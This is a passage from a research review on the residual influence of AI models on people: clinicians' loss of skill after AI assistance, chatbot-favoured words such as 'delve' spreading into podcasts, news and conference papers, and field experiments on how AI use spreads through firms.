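A retired model can also leave people less able to do a task than if they had never used it. People don't copy this loss of skill from the model, but it is still part of the model's residual influence. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that, in a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors who had become used to AI help during colonoscopies found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, less often when they worked without it. The study covered several centres and real patients, so it is more relevant to hospitals than a task with coloured squares. However, it was observational, so differences between patients or changes in working conditions could have contributed to the result.

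*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem through random assignment. It reports three experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

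Some of that gap came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The second experiment therefore used a pretest without AI, and gave the control group a sidebar that later vanished. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% for the AI group against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%), and the AI group skipped more.

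In the second experiment, how people used the assistant seemed to matter. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done similarly well on the pretest. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. Payment did not depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to persist once they could no longer ask the AI, and much less reason than a doctor with a patient has.

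Another large experiment found no loss. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer a boss's email by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Everyone then answered questions without AI about the problem's cause and the details of the task, and could earn up to about $18 for good work across both parts. On these questions, people who had used the assistant did at least as well as the control group. Among people with less education, those who had used it did about 0.17 standard deviations better.

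That was a small fraction of the 1.24 standard deviations by which the assistant had improved this group's performance on the main task. Former users did substantially better on the follow-up only if they had used the AI heavily and also made a sustained effort themselves.

The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Liu and colleagues gave people new problems, which required a skill they could have practised earlier. Cruces and colleagues asked participants about the case they had just worked on, so someone who had read the assistant's analysis attentively could remember the answer. A doctor might remember what an AI found in one patient and be no better at examining the next.

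### A missing tool or a changed person

If clinicians perform worse after losing access to an AI, that doesn't necessarily mean using it harmed them. Suppose a radiologist reads 90% of scans correctly with a model and 80% without it. The 10-point drop shows that the model was useful. If a similar radiologist who never had the model also reads 80% correctly, the two are equally skilled, and the first has only lost a tool. If the colleague reads 85% correctly, using the model may have lowered the first radiologist's unaided accuracy by 5 points.

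Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues build this comparison into what they call the residual human state, meaning the condition in which a history of interaction with AI leaves a person. It can include competence, judgement, motivation, reliance on AI and learned biases, which need not change together. The effect of that history after a delay τ is

R(τ) = X(τ) − C(τ),

where X is some measure of people who had the interaction and C is the same measure for comparable people with a different history. This is essentially the definition of residual influence applied to a person, with the delay made explicit. The comparison group must be alike at the start and must have the same time to practise, forget and get tired.

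If a hospital would otherwise have bought a rival model, researchers who want to isolate the retired model's influence should compare its users with doctors who used the rival, rather than doctors who used no AI.

Studies should state how long after an AI conversation they measured its effect, because both groups being compared keep changing. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues show this by reanalysing an experiment by Corbett and Tangen on 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology. Some discussed their misconception with an AI that tried to correct it, and others had a neutral conversation with an AI. Immediately afterwards, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower in the first group on a 0-to-100 scale. Two months later, the gap had shrunk to 20.8 points.

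The gap between the two groups narrowed by 15.8 points, but belief in the misconceptions rose by only 6.0 points in the corrected group, while it fell by 9.8 in the neutral group. Part of that fall may be a statistical artefact, since the researchers had picked the misconception each person held most strongly, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. Although the split also depends on assumptions about people who dropped out, more of the correction probably lasted than the narrower gap suggests.

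The medical evidence includes nothing like that two-month follow-up with a control group. Vicente and colleagues randomly assigned students to groups but tested them immediately after the AI was switched off. Rickard's record covers three years but has no comparison group. A study that combined random assignment with long follow-up would have clinicians work with or without a model, withdraw the model, and test both groups on new cases weeks and months later.

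### From one clinician to the next

The participants in these experiments worked alone, so the results cover only what individuals keep. Vicente and Matute suggest that AI biases could spread through human decisions, but their experiments did not test whether anyone passed an error on to someone else. The SickKids account describes a change in one clinician and gives no evidence that her colleagues adopted it.

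Experiments in which people copied a machine and then each other show that the machine's influence can fade within a few steps or last, depending on how people learn. Researchers could test this for diagnostic errors by extending the tissue task so that former users of the AI label samples for new students who have never seen it. The AI was wrong about every critical sample, and the medical students later misclassified 26%. As a rough illustration, if errors pass on in proportion to how often learners see them, students who learned from those students' labels would misclassify about 7%, and the next group about 2%, close to the control group's 1%.

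Clinicians also teach each other in words. A student who had worked out the AI's pattern could tell a colleague to treat anything more than a third dark as positive, and the colleague could adopt the whole error at once. A senior clinician could pass it on with more authority. In a clinic where one person makes most of the decisions, trainees may learn her threshold as normal practice.

Later tests and the course of an illness show clinicians whether many of their diagnoses were right, a safeguard that the tissue task lacked. But a clinician is more likely to notice that she has learned to order too many scans than too few, because the unnecessary scans keep coming back normal. If she orders too few, she may learn of a missed case only when the child gets worse or another hospital finds the problem.

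An error that clinicians learned from a model could also pass to a later model, even if no clinician taught it to another. Vicente and Matute note that developers usually train medical AI on records of past human decisions, so a model can learn a consistent misdiagnosis from those records. If doctors keep using a retired model's faulty threshold and enter the resulting diagnoses in patients' files, a successor trained on those files could learn the same threshold. Developers could reduce this risk by training on independently established outcomes, such as surgical findings, instead of the original diagnoses.

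## Words that chatbots favour in human speech and writing

The studies of clinicians followed people either for a few minutes after an AI was taken away or for years without a comparison group. Vocabulary allows a longer test because researchers can count how often people used a word such as "delve" before ChatGPT existed, while its early versions overused the word, and after later versions stopped. Hiromu Yakura, a researcher in Berlin, told Scientific American that he noticed himself using "delve" more about a year after ChatGPT came out and wondered whether other people were too.

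### Finding a model's favourite words

A marker word is one that models use much more often than people did. To find such words, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, took texts that people had written before ChatGPT, asked models to polish, improve or clarify them, and compared the two versions. Each word's score is

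ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the share of edited texts that contain the word and p₀ is the share of originals that do. A word found in one of every 1,000 originals and 50 of every 1,000 edited versions scores about 4. On scientific abstracts, "delve" scored above 4, more than any other word. "Underscore", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" scored above 2.5.

The words that chatbots favour change from one version to the next. When GPT-3.5 Turbo edited preprint abstracts, the odds that they contained "delve" rose about 380-fold, compared with about 100-fold for GPT-4 Turbo and 40-fold for GPT-4o. GPT-5, released in August 2025, uses the word less than people do, with a ratio of about 0.7.

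Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first half of a news sentence and compared the first 12 words of its continuation with what the journalist had written. Across 100,000 English sentences, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and in 16 of the journalists'. The resulting word rankings correlated at 0.85 between GPT and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only at 0.46 between GPT and Google's Gemini. A marker word can therefore suggest which family of models it came from, but is weak evidence for any one version.

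When a marker word turns up in a report, a chatbot may have put it there. An analyst who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph about "delving into the data" hasn't necessarily adopted the word. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, call this problem human-authorship indeterminacy. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from machine-learning conferences and found words such as "significant" becoming more common in both abstracts and talks, but a chatbot may also have drafted what the speakers read out. People choose their own words in unscripted conversation, so a rise there is much better evidence that they have adopted them.

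### What people said on podcasts

Yakura and colleagues have since extended their study to April 2026. They collected 1.4 million podcast episodes and kept the 824,634 in which at least two people took turns and the speech sounded spontaneous. To judge spontaneity, they trained a classifier on human ratings of hesitations, repetitions and self-corrections. They also checked what each word meant in context, so that mentions of Taylor Swift did not count towards "swift".

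The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. For each marker word, they built a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, chosen so that the mix's frequency closely followed the marker word's over the six years before ChatGPT's release. The mix for "delve" was about 24% "arc", 20% "dose" and 16% "convey", with smaller amounts of words such as "trauma" and "Mars". They left out close synonyms because a rise in "delve" might reduce the use of words like "explore". The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the gap in frequency that opened between "delve" and its mix after November 2022.

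In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than its mix between 13 and 18 months after the release. Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 comparison words, and none departed from its own mix as sharply, relative to how well the mix had fitted before the release. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 rose, 13 of them clearly, including "showcase", "boast", "meticulous" and "intricacies". Eight fell, two of them clearly, including "underscore". At its peak, the median word among the 36 was about 50% more common than its mix. The researchers also tried 28 earlier dates as false starting points and found no such acceleration in these words. "Delve", "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" also rose in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, although many of those speakers will have prepared a text.

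Anderson and colleagues compared 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Their figures show that these words are rare in speech. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which at 150 words a minute is about once in 38 hours of conversation before ChatGPT and once in 26 hours afterwards.

This 47% rise is close to the larger study's estimate, but it is based on only about 80 uses and is not statistically significant. Five words did rise significantly: "surpass" and "boast" (both by about 140%), "strategically" (88%), "align" (37%) and "significant" (17%). "Realm" fell by 18% and "crucial" by 25%, although models overuse both. Together, the 20 marker words that appeared in the recordings rose by about 23%, while 87 synonyms rose by 3%, which was not significant.

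The two studies disagree about some words. In the larger one, "crucial" rose clearly and "showcase" also rose, but "showcase" barely changed in the smaller one. Changes in who was talking may have affected the smaller sample, since Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of its earlier words and 31% of its later ones. Subject matter could also have an effect; for example, guests may have said "align" more because they were discussing how to align AI with human values. The general rise is therefore better supported than the figure for any single word. Some marker words were already becoming more common before 2022, so ChatGPT may have sped up existing trends as well as starting new ones.

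An experiment by Yakura and colleagues supports the claim that chatbots can cause such changes. In April 2026, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to prefer one of two ordinary synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasted until the next day.

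A podcast speaker might have picked up a word from ChatGPT, from an article that ChatGPT helped to write, or from a previous guest, and the podcasts don't show which. Yakura and colleagues simulated 2,000 speakers in a network with one highly connected source that always used the same word. The word also became more common among speakers with no link to the source, because they copied their neighbours. It is plausible that "delve" spread this way, but showing it would require records of who had heard whom.

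### News in 34 languages

Juzek extended the search to 7.1 billion words of news text. For each of 34 languages, he took the 20 words that GPT-4.1 mini overused most and compared their frequency in 2020–2021 with that in 2023–2024. On average, their frequency rose by 15.1%, while the frequency of comparison words that the model used about as often as journalists did fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight.

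| Language | Change in the model's 20 favourite words |
|---|---|
| Romanian | +89% |
| German | +71% |
| Czech | +50% |
| English | +26% |
| Korean | −22% |
| Japanese | −30% |
| Persian | −33% |

The overused words often had similar meanings across languages. The model overused verbs for emphasizing or highlighting in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns for importance or priority in 20. Romanian and German newsrooms could therefore come to favour words with similar meanings without copying each other.

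These are written texts, so the counts mix journalists' own habits with text that chatbots wrote for them. The set of news sites also changed from year to year, which may explain some of the falls. With the 50 most overused words instead of the top 20, the average rise shrinks to 9.9%. The data end in 2024, so they can't show what happened after the models' word choices changed.

### "Delve" after GPT-3.5

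*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record. It covers the full text of 14,262 papers, about 115.5 million words, from the 44 proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, between 1982 and 2026. The 2024 papers, submitted in September 2023, were the first that authors could have drafted with ChatGPT.

"Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. In papers of about 11,000 words, that is roughly seven uses in every ten papers in 2024 and one in every 15 in 2026. "Intricate", "realm", "unveil" and "showcase" also spiked and fell back. But "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. "Enhance", "nuance" and "emphasize" also stayed high. Of 17 published marker words, 11 were at more than double their earlier frequency in 2024, but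 only six were in 2026.

Papers about language models might quote chatbot output, so Kosch and colleagues also looked separately at papers that never mention such models. In 2024, "delve" appeared 0.59 times per 10,000 words in those papers, not far below the 0.76 in papers that do mention them. The spike therefore came mostly from how people were writing rather than from their subject.

Several broader features of the prose did not reverse.

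| Measure | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word length, in letters | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs | 58.6% | 58.7% | 63.2% |
| Variety of vocabulary (higher is more varied) | 93.6 | 91.8 | 128.9 |
| Flesch reading ease (below 30 is "very difficult") | 32.3 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped up a change in how researchers write that was already under way. They date the start of the shift towards longer words to 2021, among papers submitted more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Changes at CHI may also have affected the writing, since the conference abolished its page limits in 2021 and later grew quickly and turned towards AI as a subject. The table's figures for word length and reading ease fit that conclusion, but the other two measures had hardly moved by 2023, so most of their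 change came once authors could use chatbots. Part of the jump in 2026 may come from how the publisher produced that year's volume, and Kosch and colleagues treat the jump as provisional.

Even if chatbots caused much of the change, its persistence after 2024 would not show that authors had learned to write this way, because they still had chatbots, and the newer ones may also produce dense prose. CHI's record shows what happened when one model replaced another, but not how authors would write without AI.

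Podcasts come closer to that second test, because no model supplies a speaker's words during a conversation. The gap between "delve" and its mix peaked around mid-2024 and then closed. The table shows Yakura and colleagues' estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
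| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample across all categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

Science and technology speakers clearly dropped "delve", since the two intervals in that row don't overlap. It is less certain that they now say it less than they would have without ChatGPT. All five recent estimates are negative, but only the mixed sample's interval excludes zero. The sports figure is another reason for caution, because sports podcasters never took up the word. A 38% drop among them would mean either that they were avoiding it anyway or that the comparison words had drifted by then.

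If the drop below the expected level is real, people in 2026 are saying "delve" less than they otherwise would because early models, which few of them still use, once overused it.

"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels in speech, even though GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the early marker words. These three are the best candidates in the data for words that people kept. "Showcase" fell back in CHI papers, where a chatbot could have been supplying it, but not in speech. However, other models still in use may overuse these words, and speakers still encounter them in text from 2023 and 2024. Nobody has followed individual speakers to see whether those who picked up a word from a chatbot are the ones still using it.

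### Why the word fell

Kosch and colleagues think these words became less common in papers mainly because newer models stopped producing them. If authors had simply been avoiding known signs of chatbot use, they argue, "underscore" should have become less common too, since it appears on the same published lists.

A rough calculation shows how much a change of model could do. Suppose a model edits a share s of the text and uses a word k times as often as people do. The word's frequency is then its old frequency multiplied by

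1 + s(k − 1).

For GPT-3.5 Turbo (k = 380), a share of only about 2% is enough to raise the frequency of "delve" from 0.07 to 0.64. If the same 2% went through GPT-4o (k = 40) instead, the frequency would fall to about 0.13, and with GPT-5 it would return to 0.07. The values of k come from abstracts and may not hold for whole papers, but a change of model could plausibly account for most of the fall.

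The switch to GPT-5 may not explain the whole fall in "delve". If CHI kept its usual September deadline, researchers submitted their 2026 papers about a month after GPT-5 became available. Those who had drafted with GPT-4o would have had to delete some uses of "delve" to reach 0.06.

There is also some evidence that people were avoiding the words before the models changed. Kosch and colleagues cite work by Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta, who found that several marker words dropped sharply in academic writing in early 2024, after they became known as signs of AI. At that time, free ChatGPT users still had GPT-3.5, which OpenAI replaced with GPT-4o in May. In PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, Anderson and colleagues found that "delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words of abstracts in 2024 to about 15 in the first quarter of 2025. GPT-5 was not yet out, but GPT-4o was, so either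 the change of model or people avoiding the word could have caused this later fall.

A third possibility is that most of the words never became habits. "Delve" rose ninefold in CHI papers but by less than half in conversation, which suggests that chatbots wrote most of the extra uses. Authors who never picked up the word have no habit to break when the model stops supplying it. The evidence is even clearer for "underscore", which was still climbing in papers in 2026 but had fallen in podcasts during ChatGPT's first 18 months. It did not occur once in the recordings that Anderson and colleagues studied. Its rise in writing probably reflects how much people use chatbots.

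The explanations therefore apply to different parts of the record. In papers, the words mostly came from the models and largely disappeared when the models changed. Some people picked up "delve" in speech but stopped using it within about two years, possibly because they heard and read it less or had come to think it sounded like a chatbot.

### Stigma as a content bias

Content bias can work against a trait as well as for it. A writer who cuts "delve" because it sounds like AI is responding to what the word now suggests to readers, not to how many of her colleagues use it or the standing of the person who last used it. If she dropped it only after seeing a colleague's report criticized, payoff bias would also be involved.

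Between 2022 and 2025, the associations of "delve" changed, though its meaning stayed the same. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people first took up such words because they seemed articulate. In the copying model, β was positive at that stage and turned negative once people began to associate the same words with machine writing. If 10% of a large group use a word, that share doubles in about nine rounds with β = 0.1 and halves in about seven with β = −0.1. A negative bias also makes it hard for a word to recover, even if a few people keep using it.

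Fortune (2025) reports that many academics consciously avoid terms they associate with AI. It also reports that people who suspect a colleague of sending AI-generated messages tend to see that colleague as less collaborative and more demanding. That gives office workers a reason to avoid marker words whether or not a chatbot wrote their emails. Yakura and colleagues point out that non-native speakers, whom chatbots help to write formal English, now risk seeming less competent if they adopt the chatbots' vocabulary.

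Once "delve" had become a joke, OpenAI had a reason to stop its models from overusing it. Public mockery may therefore have led both writers and models to use the word less. Developers don't always remove a verbal habit so cleanly. OpenAI's models kept using goblin metaphors after the company discontinued their Nerdy personality.

Stigma removes the most recognizable traces of a model first and leaves the others in place, because people can only stigmatize what they recognize. "Delve" was conspicuous because it had been rare and then became common. Few readers would notice that the average word in a paper had grown by 0.4 letters, and only 3% of the participants in the picture game noticed that a chatbot was steering their choice between "mug" and "cup". The analysts in the office example might delete "delve" from their reports within weeks of reading an article about it, and still open every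 report with the chatbot's three-line summary.

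## Field experiments on how AI practices take hold in firms

Most workplace experiments on AI measure how much people use it, not whether they adopt behaviours from it. An analyst can consult a chatbot every day without adopting any of its habits, and someone who has never opened it can copy its report layout from a coworker who uses it. Use does determine how many people see a model's suggestions directly, and the reasons employees take up or avoid a tool may also apply to the habits they could learn from it.

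### Three weeks of compulsory use

In 2019 a large online education company in China had an algorithm that matched prospective pupils with teachers for a trial class. Sales staff could click a button to let the algorithm book a teacher, or pick one themselves from a list. They let the algorithm make only about a fifth of their bookings, often for the pupils who seemed least likely to buy a course.

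*How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* reports a three-week experiment with 171 of the company's workers. 59 had to use the algorithm for every booking, 53 had to book by hand, and 59 could continue to choose. Compulsory use raised workers' voluntary use of the algorithm by 15.8 percentage points in the month after the experiment. The increase did not fade during that month, according to Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*.

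The workers might simply have got used to clicking the button. Cao, Hu and colleagues, in *Appendices for “How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption”*, separate habit from learning with a model in which each worker chooses the share of bookings, a, that maximizes

E[R(a, v)] − C(a) − H(|a − a₀|).

Here R is the reward from the bookings, v is how well the worker believes the algorithm performs, C is her effort, and H is the effect of habit, meaning the discomfort of departing from her previous share, a₀. During the three weeks, a₀ was 100% for everyone in the compulsory group, so habit would have pulled them all toward the same share. But v could differ between workers, because some saw their sales improve more than others.

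Among the workers required to use the algorithm for three weeks, those whose conversion rate (the share of bookings that led to a purchase) rose most during that time also increased their use of it most afterwards. Workers who had kept their choice showed no such pattern. In CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, Xinyu Cao argues that habit alone would not produce such varied behaviour. Use also fell from 100% to about 40% once the choice returned, which suggests any habit was weak. Habit could still have contributed to the average increase.

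It is less clear that the workers learned something true about their own sales. The algorithm had no detectable effect on conversion rates, which rose by about 1.6 percentage points both in the compulsory group and among the workers who could choose. The rise varied from worker to worker by about the same amount in both groups. A typical worker made around 70 bookings in the three weeks. If one in 20 normally led to a sale, luck alone would move her rate by about 2.6 points, which is also the standard deviation in the compulsory group. Some workers may have credited the algorithm with a lucky month, the kind of superstitious learning that Levitt and March described. On average, though, the experience corrected a real mistake, since the algorithm did about as well as the staff and saved them effort.

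The workers were responding to their own results rather than their colleagues', so this was not payoff bias, and the experiment provides no evidence that they copied one another. Workers who had to use the AI sat in the same 13 sales offices as workers who could choose, but average use among those with a choice fell by only 0.3 percentage points. With data on only 47 of the workers who could choose, the study could have missed a rise of about six points.

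The algorithm also remained available throughout, so the continued use is not an influence that lasted after the tool was gone. If the company had withdrawn it, the staff would probably have retained little, because clicking a button teaches a worker almost nothing about how to choose a teacher. At most, they might have been more willing to try the next tool.

### Colleagues and managers

Colleagues seem to matter more when people are deciding whether to try a tool. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) reports on a Microsoft study of tens of thousands of its engineers, who gained access to command-line coding agents early that year. An engineer's odds of trying the agent were 216% higher if more than a quarter of her skip-level peers, the people under the same manager's manager, had used it. That would raise a 10% chance to about 26%. Whether engineers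 kept using the agent depended on how well it fitted their work.

This is strong evidence that use clusters among colleagues, but weaker evidence that they copy one another. Engineers under the same senior manager often do similar work and get the same encouragement, so they might adopt a tool together without copying. The result also doesn't establish conformist bias, because random copying would also spread a tool faster where more colleagues used it.

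*Safety First* (2026) found a similar difference between trying AI and continuing to use it. Employees who felt more psychologically safe, meaning able to take risks at work without being punished, were more likely to have adopted AI tools. Each additional point on the safety scale was associated with 30% higher odds of adoption. But among adopters, safety did not predict how often or for how long they used the tools.

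Managers can also get people to try AI by requiring it. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a firm that gave its staff access to an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% had used it by the end of the month, but the number of first-time users rose sharply once the firm required 200 queries from each employee. The requirement applied to every branch at once, so there was no comparison group. Employees may also have sent queries to meet the quota without changing how they worked.

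Encouraging employees to use AI may have a deeper effect than setting a quota. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites work by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard in which employers' encouragement substantially raised both adoption and intensity of use. But *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), on software developers, cites an earlier study that found only limited support for the idea that an organization's stance has an influence.

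None of this demonstrates prestige bias, because employees may follow a manager's instruction just to avoid trouble. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) uses a design that could help distinguish following a superior from conforming to colleagues. Participants read about an employee who sees either a superior or colleagues usually ask an AI tool or a senior analyst for advice. The employee then follows that norm or departs from it. However, the experiment measures attitudes to an imagined employee rather than what people do at work.

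These workplace studies provide no direct experimental evidence that employees copy AI practices from high-status colleagues, because none of the researchers randomly chose a respected employee to adopt a practice and then checked whether others took it up. Castro et al. (2026), in *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, registered a trial that should at least isolate the influence of peers. Every branch gives its loan officers the same AI tool and standard training, and the researchers will measure what peer facilitation adds.

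The best evidence that people copy AI practices from each other, as opposed to just using the same tools, comes from interviews. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), workers describe picking up ways of using AI from casual conversations and weekly meetings. One said she checked her AI-assisted work with a supervisor who was not inclined to use AI himself. These accounts show how a practice could pass between colleagues, but not how often it does or whom people prefer to copy.

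### When an evaluator can see the AI

An employee who gets better results with AI may still avoid it if she thinks using it makes her look bad. Almog (2026) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 US freelancers through the online labour market Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After giving an answer, each worker saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. The AI was right 85% of the time, compared with about 55% for the workers' first answers.

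A human-resources specialist then scored the workers, 30% of whom would get another session at double the pay. In the control group, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker's final answers were. In the other groups, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate a worker would be in another session with the same AI.

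Workers switched on 30.5% of the images when their switching was private and on 26.2% when it was visible. Their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when switching was visible, and their caution did not make them better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Some workers also learned that the specialist already knew of their good record on the platform, but this made no difference.

Almog's model explains how such a loss can be rational for the worker. Let κ be the chance that the AI is right and p the worker's confidence in her own answer. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever p is below κ. If she expects a penalty for relying on AI, she switches only when p is below

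κ − λ,

where λ is the size of that penalty relative to the reward for accuracy.

To see what penalty workers might expect, Almog had 93 returning workers rate other people's records, and they could earn more by rating accurate workers highly. They added about one point to a rating for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 for each percentage point of reliance on AI. A worker who expected the same treatment would switch to the AI's answer when her confidence in her own fell below 49%, instead of 85%. She would keep an answer she gave a 60% chance of being right, even though switching would raise the chance to 85%. All the raters had themselves worked under the visible condition, but they still penalized reliance on AI.

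Workers seemed to fear looking unsure of their own judgement. They could each choose one strength to include in their public feedback. In the control group, 12% chose confidence in their judgement, compared with 26% of workers who believed the feedback would also reveal whether they used more AI than average.

In the copying model, damage to a user's reputation lowers β, the advantage that makes people switch to a trait. A practice that improves the work can therefore die out because it harms the person who is seen using it. Where managers reward AI use, a practice that makes the work worse can spread. Workers would accept recommendations that they had good reason to reject, and their accuracy would fall again. LeadDev warns that adoption becomes impression management when leaders turn it into a metric.

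Almog's workers could not hide their switching, but office workers can often hide their use of AI. An analyst can present a chatbot's report layout as her own, and colleagues who admire the report may copy the layout because they think it is hers. The layout then benefits from her standing and avoids the stigma of AI. Concealment could therefore help a behaviour spread while removing the evidence of where it came from. Almog also cites a study by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas in which people under-reported their AI use even in a low-stakes university survey. If an employer asks staff which of their habits came from a chatbot, some will probably leave habits out on purpose, and others will not know where theirs came from.

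### What one person can change alone

Even employees who use AI freely may change only their own part of the work. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the software they already used for email, documents and meetings. The firms kept to this assignment for six months but did not require anyone to use Copilot for particular tasks.

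Access to Copilot reduced the time people spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. Among people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had access, the reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They answered about as many email conversations as before. Time in meetings did not change significantly, although people used Copilot most in meetings. Workers also did not become the main author of more documents, which suggests that they had not taken on different responsibilities.

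Dillon and colleagues offer two explanations for why total meeting time barely changed. One is that people may have saved time in meetings and used it to get more done there. The other is that changing a meeting takes agreement, which fits better with the finding that the types of meeting people attended also barely changed. An employee can decide for herself how to deal with her inbox, but even if her AI assistant writes good summaries, she cannot shorten the Monday meeting while her colleagues still expect to hear every update aloud.

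For the median worker with access in the study, only about 12% of close colleagues also had access. Suppose that an eight-person meeting changes only if at least half of those present have the tool, and that access is spread at random. About 4% of this worker's eight-person meetings would then change. If 37% of her colleagues had access, the average in the study's better-supplied teams, the share would rise to about 51%.

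Teams with a few more Copilot licences showed no clear additional change in how they worked, so a few more may not be enough. Dillon and colleagues caution that they could have missed an effect, since most people even in these teams lacked the tool. The one sign of change in shared work was that workers with Copilot finished co-written documents about 42 hours sooner, from an average of 288 hours. They may have done so because they could keep up with colleagues' edits more easily, without anyone agreeing to a new way of writing together.

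Average use of Copilot ranged from 6% of weeks in the firm with the lowest use to 75% in the firm with the highest. A worker's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use between workers, and their previous pattern of work explained 12%. The share of colleagues with access explained almost none of it. This does not contradict the clustering among Microsoft's engineers, because a colleague with a licence may never use Copilot, and workers can copy only the use they see.

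The software recorded how long people spent on tasks but not what they wrote, so employees could have picked up smaller habits from Copilot, such as its phrases or formats, and passed them on without the study detecting it. The results show that shared schedules and responsibilities stayed much the same in the tool's first year, when each firm could buy only 300 licences.

If shared routines need coordination, a firm could try to provide it. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. Each pair of employees had 30 minutes to write a plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud, and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

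The pairs with the fixed procedure did worse. Only 71 of 97 produced a document, compared with 93 of 97 pairs with no set method, and they averaged 10.7 out of 22, against 15.6. Many never managed to follow the procedure. Of the 165 people in that condition who described what they had done, 47% could not meet their partner, and only 22% met and used Copilot together as intended. Official instructions are little help if people cannot carry them out, as with the hard strategy that Weick and Gilfillan taught their laboratory groups.

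The experiment has serious flaws. All the pairs with no set method worked in the morning and all those with the procedure in the afternoon, so tiredness may account for some of the gap. An AI model graded the documents and favoured longer ones, which explained about a third of the gap. The procedure came from people rather than Copilot, and nobody checked whether any pair used it again. The experiment is therefore better evidence on whether imposing a joint routine makes work worse than on whether such a routine lasts.

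In a later task, the same afternoon group learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", while the morning group had ordinary training in the software's features. Among those who submitted a document, 77% of the afternoon group got a perfect score, compared with 62% of the morning group. But average scores did not differ significantly, and more than half of the afternoon group submitted nothing. Farach and colleagues' sensitivity checks cannot rule out that the "thought partner" training had no effect or did some harm.

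Individual use may also affect how often colleagues can copy one another. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), an experiment with imagined work situations, using AI for a task made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* reports the opposite in a field experiment, where adopting AI led to more connections between employees. The field result deserves more weight because it concerns actual working relationships rather than intentions. More connections would give behaviour that starts with AI more ways to spread through a firm, even if employees first made contact for other reasons.

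### Writing for a machine that judges emails

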